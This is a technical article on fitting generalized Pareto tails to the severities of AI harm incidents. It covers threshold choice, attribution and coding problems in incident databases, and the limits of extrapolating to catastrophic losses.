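# Extreme value theory and AI harm data: fitting severity tails and the limits of extrapolation

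## Severity tails and the generalized Pareto distribution

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values of a quantity, such as the highest flood or the costliest insurance claim. Its usual purpose is to estimate how often events larger than any in the data will happen. Coles (2001), in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, gives the example of a sea wall that must last 100 years when its designers have only ten years of measured sea levels. Civil engineers were among the first to use the theory. Insurers adopted it for large claims, and McNeil (1997), in *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*, applied it to large fire losses in Denmark.

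People who assess AI risks face the same kind of problem. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. But the harms recorded so far are mostly small. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, a database that rates each incident from 0 to 5 on several kinds of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents had a rating of 1 and ten had a rating of 5. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, cites a lawsuit over false statements by Google's AI search that allegedly cost a solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. The report reserves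 the term "societal-scale" for catastrophes above $50 billion, and no AI harm on record comes near that. Can an assessor use the recorded harms to estimate the probability of one that large?

Extreme value theory is the standard tool for estimating the probability of events more extreme than any observed. Coles concedes that extending a model to unseen levels takes "a leap of faith", but defends it by arguing that practical decisions require some extrapolation and that no serious alternative exists. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) are more worried. In *Dark Speculation*, they call inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem, and they think it is especially serious for AI, where many possible harms have not yet happened or been imagined.

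### Severity and its tail

Severity is the size of one harmful event on a single scale, such as dollars lost or people killed. If X is the severity of an event picked at random, the distribution function F(x) is the probability that X is at most x. The exceedance curve plots 1 − F(x), the share of events more severe than x. The curve falls towards zero as x grows, and its right-hand part, which describes the largest events, is called the tail. Estimating how likely an event is to be catastrophic requires knowing how fast the curve falls in the tail.

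The average severity is a poor guide to the largest losses. A thousand losses of $1 million each have about the same average as 999 trivial losses and one of $1 billion. The average can also be unstable, because a few events may make up most of the total. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025), in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, note that the larger claims dominate the sum an insurer pays out, so a single new claim can change the average substantially.

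Fitting a familiar curve to all the data doesn't help much either. A standard fit gives every incident the same weight, and in the MIT data incidents rated 1 outnumber those rated 5 by more than a hundred to one, so small harms would determine the curve's shape. (The ratings only rank harms and are not dollar amounts, which is a separate difficulty.) Curves that are close for small harms can differ greatly for large ones. Suppose a set of losses is described by either the exponential curve 1 − F(x) = 2^(−x) or the curve 1 − F(x) = 1/(1 + x), with x in millions of dollars. Both put half of all losses below $1 million, and up to that point they are never more than five percentage points apart. But the exponential curve puts only about one loss in a million above $20 million, while the other puts one in 21 above that amount.

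The remedy is to let only the large events determine the tail. *Extremes and regular variation* (2020) describes the trade-off in deciding how many events to keep. Keeping only the very highest values discards information and may leave too little data, but keeping too many lets ordinary events distort the picture of the tail. The peaks-over-threshold method is a compromise in which the analyst picks a threshold, u, and fits the tail to the events above it. These events are called exceedances, and k is the number of them. The excess of an event of size X is X − u, the amount by which it passes the threshold, so a $10 million harm has an excess of $9 million over a threshold of $1 million.

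### The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem

Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan in 1974, and James Pickands in 1975, showed that for a wide class of distributions, the distribution of the excesses approaches a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) as the threshold rises. The method would be of little use if every kind of data needed its own curve for the excesses, but this one family serves for nearly every kind. The result resembles the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent quantities approach the normal curve, largely regardless of how the individual quantities are distributed.

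In symbols, the share of exceedances with an excess greater than y is a ratio of two heights on the exceedance curve:

P(X − u > y | X > u) = (1 − F(u + y)) / (1 − F(u))

As u moves towards the upper end of the distribution, which is infinity if severity has no upper limit, this ratio gets ever closer to the survival function of a GPD:

P(excess greater than y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here ξ is the shape parameter and σ > 0 is the scale parameter. The value of σ depends on the threshold, but the limiting value of ξ does not.

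Coles derives the formula from an older result about maxima. For large n, the largest of n events often has a distribution close to exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/s]^(−1/ξ)), where μ and s are constants for location and scale. The largest of n independent events is at most z only if all n of them are, so F(z)^n must be close to the same expression. Now take logarithms. When F(z) is near 1, log F(z) is close to −(1 − F(z)), which leaves

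1 − F(z) ≈ (1/n) [1 + ξ(z − μ)/s]^(−1/ξ)

Dividing the value at u + y by the value at u cancels the n and gives the GPD formula with σ = s + ξ(u − μ). The theorem covers distributions whose maxima, after rescaling, converge to a limit of this kind. Pickands (1975) wrote in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics* that his condition "holds for all common continuous distribution functions". Deaths come in whole numbers, so *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) uses a discrete version of the GPD for fatalities.

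This form of the theorem assumes that events are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, and that the threshold is high enough for the limit to be a good approximation. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI harms.

Independence is doubtful because so many products share the same few models. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could cause many losses at once. It is also doubtful that the distribution of severities stays the same over time. They contrast an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with the far larger claims of 2025, and they estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. If severities are shifting at a similar pace, a five-year record mixes several distributions, and a tail fitted to it may not describe next year's harms.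 Extensions of the theory exist for such cases. For example, the model in *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process* (2026) allows events to arrive in clusters and lets the distribution of excesses vary between clusters. But a more complex model has more to estimate, and a short record may contain too few large events for that.

The theorem describes a limit and gives no general figure for how high the threshold must be. One of Coles's examples, the distribution F(x) = exp(−1/x), shows how the approximation error shrinks as the threshold rises. Its limiting GPD has ξ = 1 and σ = u, which implies that exactly half of the values above the threshold u are more than twice u. The true share is 62% with a threshold of 1, 51% with a threshold of 10 and 50.1% with a threshold of 100. For an exponential distribution, the GPD is exact at any threshold.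 An analyst with real data does not know the true distribution and cannot compute the error, so they must use indirect checks to choose the threshold.

### What the shape and scale parameters mean

The scale parameter σ has the same unit as severity and sets the typical size of an excess. It is not a standard deviation. The shape parameter ξ has no unit and determines how heavy the tail is.

When ξ is below 0, severity has an upper limit of u − σ/ξ. Coles estimates ξ at about −0.35 for extreme cold at the Wooster weather station in Ohio.

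When ξ equals 0, the formula takes its limiting form, e^(−y/σ), which gives the exponential distribution. Each increase of σ in y then excludes about 63% of the remaining events.

When ξ is above 0, severity has no upper limit and the tail falls like a power law. Far into the tail, doubling the excess divides the share of events that exceed it by about 2^(1/ξ), which is 32 if ξ is 0.2 and 2.4 if ξ is 0.8. Daily rainfall in one of Coles's data sets has a ξ of about 0.18. For large marine liability claims, Albrecher and Beirlant report values between 0.8 and 1.1.

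The table shows how much depends on ξ. In every row the threshold is $1 million and σ is $2 million.

| ξ | Exceedances above $3 million | Above $10 million | Above $25 million | Mean excess | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | none (limit is $5 million) | none | $1.3 million | finite |
| 0 | 37% | 1.1% | 0.0006% | $2 million | finite |
| 0.5 | 44% | 9.5% | 2.0% | $4 million | infinite |
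| 0.8 | 48% | 15% | 5.2% | $10 million | infinite |
| 1 | 50% | 18% | 7.7% | infinite | infinite |

The last two columns follow from the power law. The mean excess is the area under the survival function, which eventually falls in proportion to y^(−1/ξ) when ξ is positive. That area is finite only if 1/ξ is greater than 1, so the mean excess is σ/(1 − ξ) when ξ is below 1 and infinite otherwise. The variance depends on squared severities, which grow faster, so it is infinite from ξ = 1/2 upwards.

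An infinite mean is a property of the fitted curve, since every actual record of harms has a finite average. But that average never settles, because however long the record, an event large enough to raise it again will eventually arrive. With ξ between 1/2 and 1, the average eventually settles, but slowly, and the usual margin of error is unavailable because it requires a finite variance. Some fitting methods also fail. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) estimates the GPD from the mean and variance of the excesses, so it has to restrict ξ to values below 1/2.

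Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, warn that many results that hold when the mean is finite fail, or even reverse, when it is infinite. For example, an insurer normally becomes safer by pooling more policies, but Trout and colleagues point out that with a heavy enough tail, one loss can dwarf the rest of the portfolio, and each new policy then adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium. They think AI losses could develop such a tail if little is done to control the largest risks, but they do not estimate ξ for AI.

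The scale parameter can change with the threshold, which matters when analysts compare fits. If a GPD with shape ξ and scale σ describes the excesses over u exactly, then the excesses over any higher threshold v follow a GPD with the same shape and scale σ + ξ(v − u). When ξ is positive, the typical excess grows as the threshold rises. Two studies of the same harms can therefore report quite different values of σ simply because they use different thresholds.

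### From severity to annual frequency

The GPD describes the size of exceedances. Estimating how often harms of a given size occur also requires a model of the number of exceedances in a period, usually a Poisson distribution. This distribution applies when there are many independent opportunities for an event, each with a small chance of producing one. *A Bayesian block maxima over threshold approach applied to corrosion assessment* (2025) combines a Poisson count with GPD sizes in the same way to model the corrosion of heat-exchanger tubes.

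If λ is the average number of exceedances a year, the annual frequency of harms above any severity x beyond the threshold is the rate times the survival function:

annual frequency above x = λ × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The simplest estimate of λ is k divided by the number of years in the record. This assumes a constant rate, which is probably wrong for AI. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford AI Index counts of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. These counts include incidents of every size, so they do not show directly how the rate of large harms has changed, but they make a constant rate hard to justify. The rate per unit of use does not appear constant either. Trout and colleagues describe an index of incidents that roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%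 over the period. They consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. An assessor estimating next year's frequency still has to make assumptions about growth in use as well as about safety.

In an invented example, 25 AI harms exceed $1 million in five years, and the largest is $25 million. The fitted GPD has a σ of $2 million and a ξ of 0.8, which is at the lower end of the range for marine liability claims.

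The rate is 25/5, or 5 exceedances a year. A harm of $10 million has an excess of $9 million, and in millions of dollars the survival function gives

(1 + 0.8 × 9/2)^(−1/0.8) = 4.6^(−1.25) ≈ 0.148

About 15% of exceedances are therefore above $10 million. At five exceedances a year, that gives 5 × 0.148 ≈ 0.74 such harms a year, or one every 16 months on average. The expected number over the five years of the record is 3.7. Under the Poisson model, the chance of at least one in any given year is 1 − e^(−0.74), or 52%.

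In the same fit, the median exceedance is about $2.9 million and the mean is $11 million, with only 13% of exceedances above the mean. Moving the threshold to $5 million would lower the rate to 1.51 a year and raise σ to $5.2 million, but the frequency of events above $10 million would still be 0.74 a year. With real data, the two thresholds would give somewhat different estimates, partly because 25 events are too few to estimate either parameter precisely.

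Those margins matter most for ξ. Carpenter and colleagues use the same two-part structure to describe catastrophic losses from AI, and the simplest severity distribution they mention is the exponential, for which ξ is 0. If the example record's rate and σ stay the same, an exponential tail implies 0.056 harms above $10 million a year, or one every 18 years. The fitted tail implies 13 times as many, even though $10 million is well inside the range of the data.

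## Turning AI incident records into severity data

The example record is a clean list of 25 dollar amounts. Public records of AI harms are collections of incident reports, mostly from the news, and many reports give no figure for the harm. To turn them into severities, an analyst has to define an event, decide which harms AI caused or enabled, choose a unit, remove duplicates and work out which harms the record leaves out. These decisions can matter more than the statistics that follow. For example, the largest financial loss so far is about $26 million or about $6.3 billion, depending on the attribution rule.

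### The main incident collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of reports that anyone can submit and that editors review. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify 1,600 AIID incidents by cause, type of harm and severity. As Mylius (2025) explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, the model first summarises the reports and lists the harms. In a second request, it rates their severity from the list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings.

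The OECD runs a monitor that searches the news automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day. An event is an incident if AI led to harm and a hazard if it plausibly could have. Hazards should be excluded from a tail fit because they have no severity.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a narrower list of cyberattacks in which attackers used or may have used AI. It had 289 entries by 17 November 2026, 177 of them from that year. AI assisted a human attacker in 197 cases and ran the attack on its own in 25.

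All of these collections depend on what becomes public. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that news-based databases capture only a fraction of AI harms and favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. They add that counts can rise because reporting or AI use increases, even if the harm per use does not change.

### What counts as one event

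There was still no agreed definition of an AI incident in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). Each major repository uses its own, as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes. The OECD's definition covers a "series of events", while AIAAIC, another public repository, requires a "sudden" event. A harm that builds up over months could therefore count as an incident in one repository but not in the other.

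Entries in the same collection also differ in how many harms they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six entries were about individual people, but three were composites, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. An analyst who treats each entry as one event gives a single person's case the same weight as a report about thousands of people.

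Splitting or merging events changes the tail. Suppose the $25 million harm in the example record was a fraud campaign that took $500,000 from each of 50 victims. The campaign is the largest harm in the record if it is counted as one event, but if each victim's loss is counted separately, all 50 losses fall below the $1 million threshold and are excluded from the tail.

The right choice depends on the question. An insurer that covers individual firms needs the loss per firm. For estimates of catastrophe, merging harms that share a root cause makes more sense, since one flaw in a widely used model could cause many moderate losses that add up to a huge one. Merging also removes some of the dependence between events that makes the theorem less applicable. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) reports that EU financial rules already require firms to combine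 related computing incidents with the same root cause, whereas California's AI incident law, SB 53, has no rule for combining them.

Some harms are continuing conditions with no clear start or final size, so they don't divide into events. For example, Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. The peaks-over-threshold method could include a condition like this only if the analyst divided it into arbitrary periods.

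An annual total combines many events, so it can't be used as a single data point either. SecureWorld (2026), a security news site, reports that the FBI received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million. Treated as one event, that total would be 36 times the largest harm in the example record, but the average loss was about $40,000. If every victim lost the average amount, no loss was above $1 million. The total would be the same if 20 victims lost $40 million each and the others lost about $4,200 each, but then 20 losses would be above $1 million. The total does limit the number of losses above $1 million to fewer than 893, but it provides almost no information about ξ.

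### Attribution and the largest harm on record

AI is rarely the only cause of a harm. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, CSET requires the harm to follow from the AI system's behaviour, but allows it to have other causes too. Harm from a hiring tool that discriminates between applicants by name meets this test, but a child's accidental call to an expensive number does not meet it merely because the phone has an AI assistant.

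The rule is harder to apply to crime, because victims often can't tell whether the criminals used AI. The FBI's figures include only the cases in which victims noticed AI and reported it. Those cases accounted for $632 million of investment fraud in 2025, about 7% of the $8.65 billion total, but the true share could be much higher.

*AI Hacking Incidents* grades the evidence that attackers used AI. It lists 146 attacks as confirmed, usually because an AI provider, victim, government or lead investigator said the attackers used AI and gave evidence. Another 110 have strong but indirect evidence, such as code that a language model appears to have written. The remaining 33 are only suspected. An analyst can record a similar grade for every event, then fit the tail to the confirmed cases alone and again to all the cases. The difference between the two fits shows how much the estimated tail depends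 on which attacks are attributed to AI.

The gap is very large for the largest financial loss. Wei and Heim mention a $25.6 million scam in which fraudsters in Hong Kong used deepfake video of company staff to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer the money. A voice-cloning fraud in 2020 reportedly took $35 million. AI produced the deception itself in both cases.

A looser rule would count any theft by a group that uses AI. In October 2026, hackers moved roughly $6.3 billion out of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in about 20 minutes, according to *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026). The FBI blamed North Korea, and security experts believe that North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people, according to *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026). That belief is about the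 hackers' general methods and doesn't establish that the Binance theft depended on AI.

The table compares each loss with $50 billion, the lower limit Trout and colleagues use for a societal-scale catastrophe. The last column gives the extrapolation ratio, the severity a claim is about divided by the largest severity observed.

| Attribution rule | Largest loss | Extrapolation ratio for $50 billion |
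|---|---|---|
| AI produced the deception, confirmed cases only | $25.6 million | about 2,000 |
| AI produced the deception, including less certain reports | $35 million | about 1,400 |
| Any theft by a group believed to use AI | $6.3 billion | about 8 |

The loose rule seems to make the tail much easier to estimate, but the tail would then mostly describe thefts by state-backed hackers, some of which might have succeeded without AI. The analyst would also have to apply the rule to smaller thefts, such as the $387 million taken from the exchange Bitget in September. *North Korea accused of plundering Bitget for $387 million* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes that theft as the largest cryptocurrency hack of the year up to then. Adding only the Binance theft to a record that otherwise follows the strict rule would make the tail look far too heavy. Even under a consistent rule, one event can dominate.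 TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts North Korea's thefts for 2026 at $7.4 billion, and the Binance theft is about 85% of that.

The wave of cyberattacks in October 2026 raises both problems. Experts attributed it to powerful new AI models, according to Forlini's *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (2026), and Independent Australia's *Black October* lists corporations, financial institutions, governments and critical infrastructure among those affected. If attackers exploited a shared weakness, a root-cause rule would merge those attacks into one event, but there is no agreed total for its cost. If the attacks are separate events, they are still not independent. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) describes security firms that had run out of staff to help. A victim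 who can't get help will probably lose more, so the size of one loss may depend on how many others occur at the same time.

The largest death toll also depends on attribution. The MIT data include algorithmic and automated systems as well as AI, and Giudici and colleagues show a 2018 entry in which aircraft passengers and crew suffered physical harm at level 4. The description fits the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. An automated flight-control system contributed to both crashes, but it followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so a stricter definition of AI would exclude it. The largest toll also depends on whether the crashes count as one event or as two, with 189 and 157 deaths. The chatbot cases that Mengesha and colleagues found involve one death each.

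### Units and severity scales

Fitting a tail requires measuring the severity of every incident in the same unit. Dollars and deaths are the obvious choices, because CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* finds that data on tangible harms are more consistent and less noisy than data on intangible ones. Even so, *Mapping the unknown* (Alfi and Cone, 2026) reports that there is no consistent way to track what AI incidents cost. An analyst can convert deaths into dollars, but the dollar value chosen for a life then affects the fit. At an assumed $10 million per life, the 737 MAX crashes would count as about $3.5 billion in harm, more than the Bitget theft but less than the Binance one.

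The MIT tracker avoids the problem by rating each type of harm separately. The ratings do have numerical criteria, at least in the version that MIT FutureTech gave to experts in a survey on AI risks:

| Level | Direct financial loss | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under $10,000 | no injuries or minor ones |
| 2 | $10,000 to $1 million | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths |
| 3 | $1 million to $100 million | 1 to 99 casualties |
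| 4 | $100 million to $10 billion | mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths |
| 5 | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | more than 1 million deaths |

The levels are so wide that the Bitget and Binance thefts would both be at level 4, although one was 16 times as large as the other. No level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The levels are also not comparable between columns. Mylius, whose work is part of the basis for the survey's scale, does not claim that a 4 for one type of harm equals a 4 for another.

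The tracker may not use exactly these cut-offs. Its published counts include ten incidents at level 5 for direct financial harm, which by the survey's cut-offs would have cost at least $1 trillion in total. That did not happen, so either the tracker applies level 5 to much smaller losses or the language model's ratings are wrong. An analyst who used the survey's cut-offs to convert these ratings into dollars would fit the tail to losses that never occurred.

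Evidence on the accuracy of the ratings is limited. Mylius's spot checks in 2025 suggested that the model's rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since said that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, though it describes the supporting article as forthcoming. Even good overall agreement can leave serious errors in the tail, because small harms far outnumber large ones. If the model mistakenly rated 1% of the 1,166 level 1 incidents for direct financial harm as level 3, it would create about 12 false harms above $1 million, nearly half as many as the example record contains.

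Older ratings in the AI Incident Database don't solve the problem. Human annotators using an earlier scale, *CSETv0*, rated 46 incidents negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, and marked 16 unclear. The scale defines its levels in words, without dollar limits, and includes harms that nearly happened.

### What banded severities reveal about the tail

Ratings that only rank harms contain almost no information about ξ. For example, if severities follow an exponential distribution, ξ is 0. Replacing every severity x with e^x turns the tail into a power law, with a positive ξ, but every incident keeps its rating if the cut-offs between levels are also transformed this way. An analyst who doesn't know the cut-offs therefore can't use the ratings to tell the two tails apart.

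Known cut-offs help. The statistical term for severities known only to lie within a range is interval-censored, and an analyst can still fit a GPD to them. With exact severities, the fit compares how well different curves predict each individual value. With bands, it uses the probability of each band. If S(y) is the GPD survival function, an exceedance lies between a and b with probability

S(a − u) − S(b − u)

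The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all exceedances, and the analyst chooses the σ and ξ that maximize it. If the top band has no upper limit, its second term is zero. The threshold must be at the edge of a band, because otherwise the analyst can't tell which events in that band exceed it.

Estimating both σ and ξ requires at least three bands, and each should contain some events. The shares of exceedances in the bands must add up to 1, so two bands provide only one independent number. An open top band also leaves out the most informative part of the data, because it records how many harms passed its lower limit but not how far they passed it.

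The example record illustrates the problem. All 25 harms are between $1 million and $25 million, so on the survey's scale they would all be at level 3. The likelihood is then the probability that 25 exceedances all stay below $100 million:

(1 − S(99))^25

If σ is $2 million, this is almost exactly 1 for a ξ of 0, 0.78 for a ξ of 0.8 and 0.61 for a ξ of 1. All three tails are compatible with the data, and the lightest fits slightly better, even though the fit to the exact amounts gave a ξ of 0.8. Narrower bands would distinguish the tails better. With an extra cut-off at $10 million, the expected number of harms above it is 0.3 for the exponential tail and 3.7 for the tail with a ξ of 0.8. The contrast is weaker if σ can vary too, but the bands would still provide some information about the shape. If reports give even rough loss figures, recording a range for each event is therefore better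 than using the ratings.

### Duplicates and missing harms

Large harms attract more reports, so duplicates are most likely among the largest events, which matter most for fitting the tail. *RiskNet* (2026), a data set built from news, groups about 264,700 reports into 54,386 incidents, an average of 4.9 reports each. The OECD monitor uses a language model to check whether each new event matches any of the ten most similar ones on file. But it adds articles to an event for only four days, so later articles are likely to become a separate event, and investigations and lawsuits over a large harm can continue for years. Analysts should therefore check the largest events by hand, which is feasible because there are few of them. They should not match events by loss amount alone, because reports of the same loss can give different figures.

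Missing harms are harder to fix, except when a source leaves out every loss below a fixed amount. The threshold then only needs to be at or above that amount, or at or above the highest cut-off if sources have different ones. *AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) uses records from US banks and drops all losses below $20,000, because that was the highest cut-off any of the banks used.

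In news-based collections, which have no fixed cut-off, the chance that a harm is recorded probably rises gradually with its size. This makes the tail look heavier than it is. Suppose the true ξ is 0.8 and a harm ten times as large is twice as likely to be recorded. For a power-law tail, the exponent 1/ξ then falls from 1.25 to about 0.95, so the recorded harms have a ξ of about 1.05. An analyst who fitted the recorded data would conclude that the mean was infinite, although the true mean is finite.

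Secrecy has the opposite effect if companies manage to hide their largest losses, and bank data suggest that this is a real concern. McLemore and Mihov cite research showing that public sources often omit major losses as well as small ones. Their own study used 259,408 losses from confidential reports to the Federal Reserve, while earlier studies of commercial databases built from public information had about 7,300 and 2,426. These counts are not directly comparable because the commercial databases cover different firms and periods. An analyst of AI incidents can't easily tell which of the two effects is larger.

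### Evidence from bank losses

The same study comes closest to a systematic record of how AI use relates to severe financial losses. It covers 36 large US bank holding companies from 2010 to 2018. McLemore and Mihov measured each bank's AI investment by the share of its employees with AI skills, and compared this with its losses from fraud, legal claims, system failures and other operational problems. An increase of one standard deviation in AI investment was associated with 24% higher quarterly losses, or about $12 million for the median bank.

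Severe losses were also 22% to 30% more frequent at banks with one standard deviation more AI investment. The range covers three definitions of a severe loss, with cutoffs at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of losses relative to the bank's assets.

Banks might have invested in AI because they were already losing money. To test this, the study used the banks' older hiring ties to universities that were strong in AI research. Those ties made it easier to hire AI staff but should not otherwise have affected losses. The relationship between AI investment and losses remained. It was strongest for losses from fraud by outsiders, problems with clients and products, and system failures, and it was weaker at banks with better risk management.

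The study supports the view that adopting AI can increase large losses as well as small ones. It does not identify which losses AI caused, and its data end before generative AI was widely used. The increase appeared about a year after the investment and did not last, which suggests that part of it came from difficulty introducing new systems.

A rise in the number of severe losses doesn't necessarily mean a heavier tail. If AI raised the number of losses of every size by a quarter, λ would rise by a quarter and ξ would stay the same. The increases at the three percentiles were fairly similar, as one would expect in that case. An analyst could use the result to raise the estimated frequency of large harms, but not as evidence about ξ.

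### Published fits and new reporting laws

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a GPD fit to the severities of AI incidents. One of the nearest results is in *RiskNet*, which fits a power law to the number of news reports per incident, with an exponent of about 2.53. That exponent describes the density, so the corresponding ξ is 1/(2.53 − 1), or about 0.65. But the number of reports measures media attention rather than severity, and a minor celebrity scandal can attract more coverage than a costly fraud.

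*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) comes closer to measuring harm. It fits a power law to a weighted count of victims in cyber incidents and finds an exponent of 1.74, so events ten times as large are about 5.5 times as rare. The corresponding ξ is about 1.35, which gives the fitted distribution an infinite mean. A statistical test did not reject the power law. However, the data cover cyber incidents in general, and the number of victims may not be proportional to the cost. Perrier's *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) discusses AI catastrophes directly, but it is a theoretical analysis of how sudden changes in AI systems could produce heavy-tailed damage. None of these values can replace an estimate based on AI harms.

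New laws will add some data, but little of the kind a tail fit needs. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in 2027. According to Mengesha and colleagues, both apply to only a handful of frontier developers and cover catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control over AI systems. Neither law requires the reports to be made public. Gomez and colleagues report that SB 53 covers a single incident only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The tail fitted to the example record implies a harm above $1 billion about once in 360 years, so several years without a report would hardly change the estimate. Nearly all the information about the tail would have to come from harms between about $1 million and $1 billion, most of which these laws do not cover. Banking rules are a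 better model because they require banks to report every loss above a low fixed amount.

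## Choosing the threshold above which to fit

The example record uses a threshold of $1 million, but the theorem doesn't require that amount. A lower threshold would add events but could bias the estimate of ξ, while a higher one would leave fewer events and make the estimate more variable.

Suppose the record also contains 45 harms between $250,000 and $1 million. The table gives invented fits at four thresholds. The intervals for ξ use its large-sample standard error, (1 + ξ)/√k.

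| Threshold | k | σ | Estimated ξ | 95% interval for ξ | Harms above $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 70 | $0.5 million | 1.1 | 0.6 to 1.6 | one in 10 years |
| $1 million | 25 | $2 million | 0.8 | 0.1 to 1.5 | one in 20 years |
| $2 million | 16 | $4 million | 0.5 | −0.2 to 1.2 | one in 55 years |
| $5 million | 8 | $6.5 million | 0.2 | −0.6 to 1.0 | one in 580 years |

All four fits imply about eight harms above $5 million in five years, so they are hard to tell apart within the data. For harms above $100 million, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 60.

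Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 methods for choosing a threshold and find none entirely satisfactory. They conclude that there is no "correct threshold" because in most data the tail emerges gradually. When they applied the methods to 154 floods on the River Nidd in England, the chosen thresholds left between 6 and 153 floods above them (exceedances). They suggest keeping at least about 20 exceedances, which would rule out the $2 million and $5 million thresholds in the table.

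Even a high threshold may not remove the bias. If severities are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution, the limiting value of ξ is 0. Belzile and Davison fitted a GPD to a million simulated lognormal exceedances and estimated ξ at 0.28 with the threshold at the 80th percentile and 0.22 with it at the 99th. Yet these fits estimated the 99.9th percentile to within 3% of its true value. A fit can therefore be accurate a short way past the threshold and still have the wrong ξ for much larger events.

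### Mean excess, stability and Hill plots

The mean excess at a threshold v is the average amount by which the events above v exceed it. If a GPD holds above u and ξ is below 1, then for any v from u upwards

e(v) = (σ + ξ(v − u)) / (1 − ξ)

For a generalized Pareto tail with shape ξ < 1, the expected excess over a threshold v is a straight line in v with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). An analyst plots the average excess in the data against v and looks for the lowest threshold above which the points lie roughly on a line. If the line rises, ξ is positive; if it is flat, the tail is exponential; and if it falls, severity has an upper limit.

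Das and Dey (2016), in *Analyzing fatal accidents in aviation using extreme value theory*, used this plot for 15,187 fatal accidents and judged that the line began at about 25 deaths. They then fitted the GPD at thresholds of 15, 24, 35 and 50 deaths. At 15 there were 162 exceedances and ξ was −0.04, while at 35 there were 107 and ξ was −0.23. This seemingly small change in ξ lowers the implied upper limit on deaths in one accident from about 1,900 to about 470. A comparison of observed and fitted quantiles showed a clear misfit only at 15, and Das and Dey chose 24.

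The plot is much less useful for very heavy tails. When ξ reaches 1, the mean excess is infinite and there is no line to find. The plotted points are still finite, but they mostly reflect the largest event. The plot can also mislead when ξ is well below 1. For the example record, the formula gives a mean excess of $26 million at a threshold of $5 million. But the largest harm in the record is $25 million, so no excess over that threshold can be more than $20 million. The points therefore fall below the line, and an analyst could mistake the bend for a lighter tail.

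To make a parameter stability plot, which doesn't rely on averages, the analyst fits a GPD at each candidate threshold and plots the estimates of ξ with their intervals. If the GPD holds above some threshold, ξ should be the same at every higher one, and so should the adjusted scale σ − ξv, where σ is the scale fitted at threshold v. A common rule is to choose the lowest threshold whose interval for ξ contains all the estimates at higher thresholds. In the table, $250,000 fails this test because its interval excludes the estimates of 0.5 and 0.2. The interval at $1 million contains both, so $1 million is the threshold to use under this rule.

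That result is weak evidence that the GPD holds above $1 million. The interval is so wide that it would contain almost any plausible estimate. The fits also share events, so their estimates tend to move together and can look stable by chance. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (Murphy, Tawn and Varty, 2023) reports that for the River Nidd, low thresholds give a ξ of about 0.5 and high ones give about −0.5. An analyst could therefore defend either a very heavy tail or one with an upper limit.

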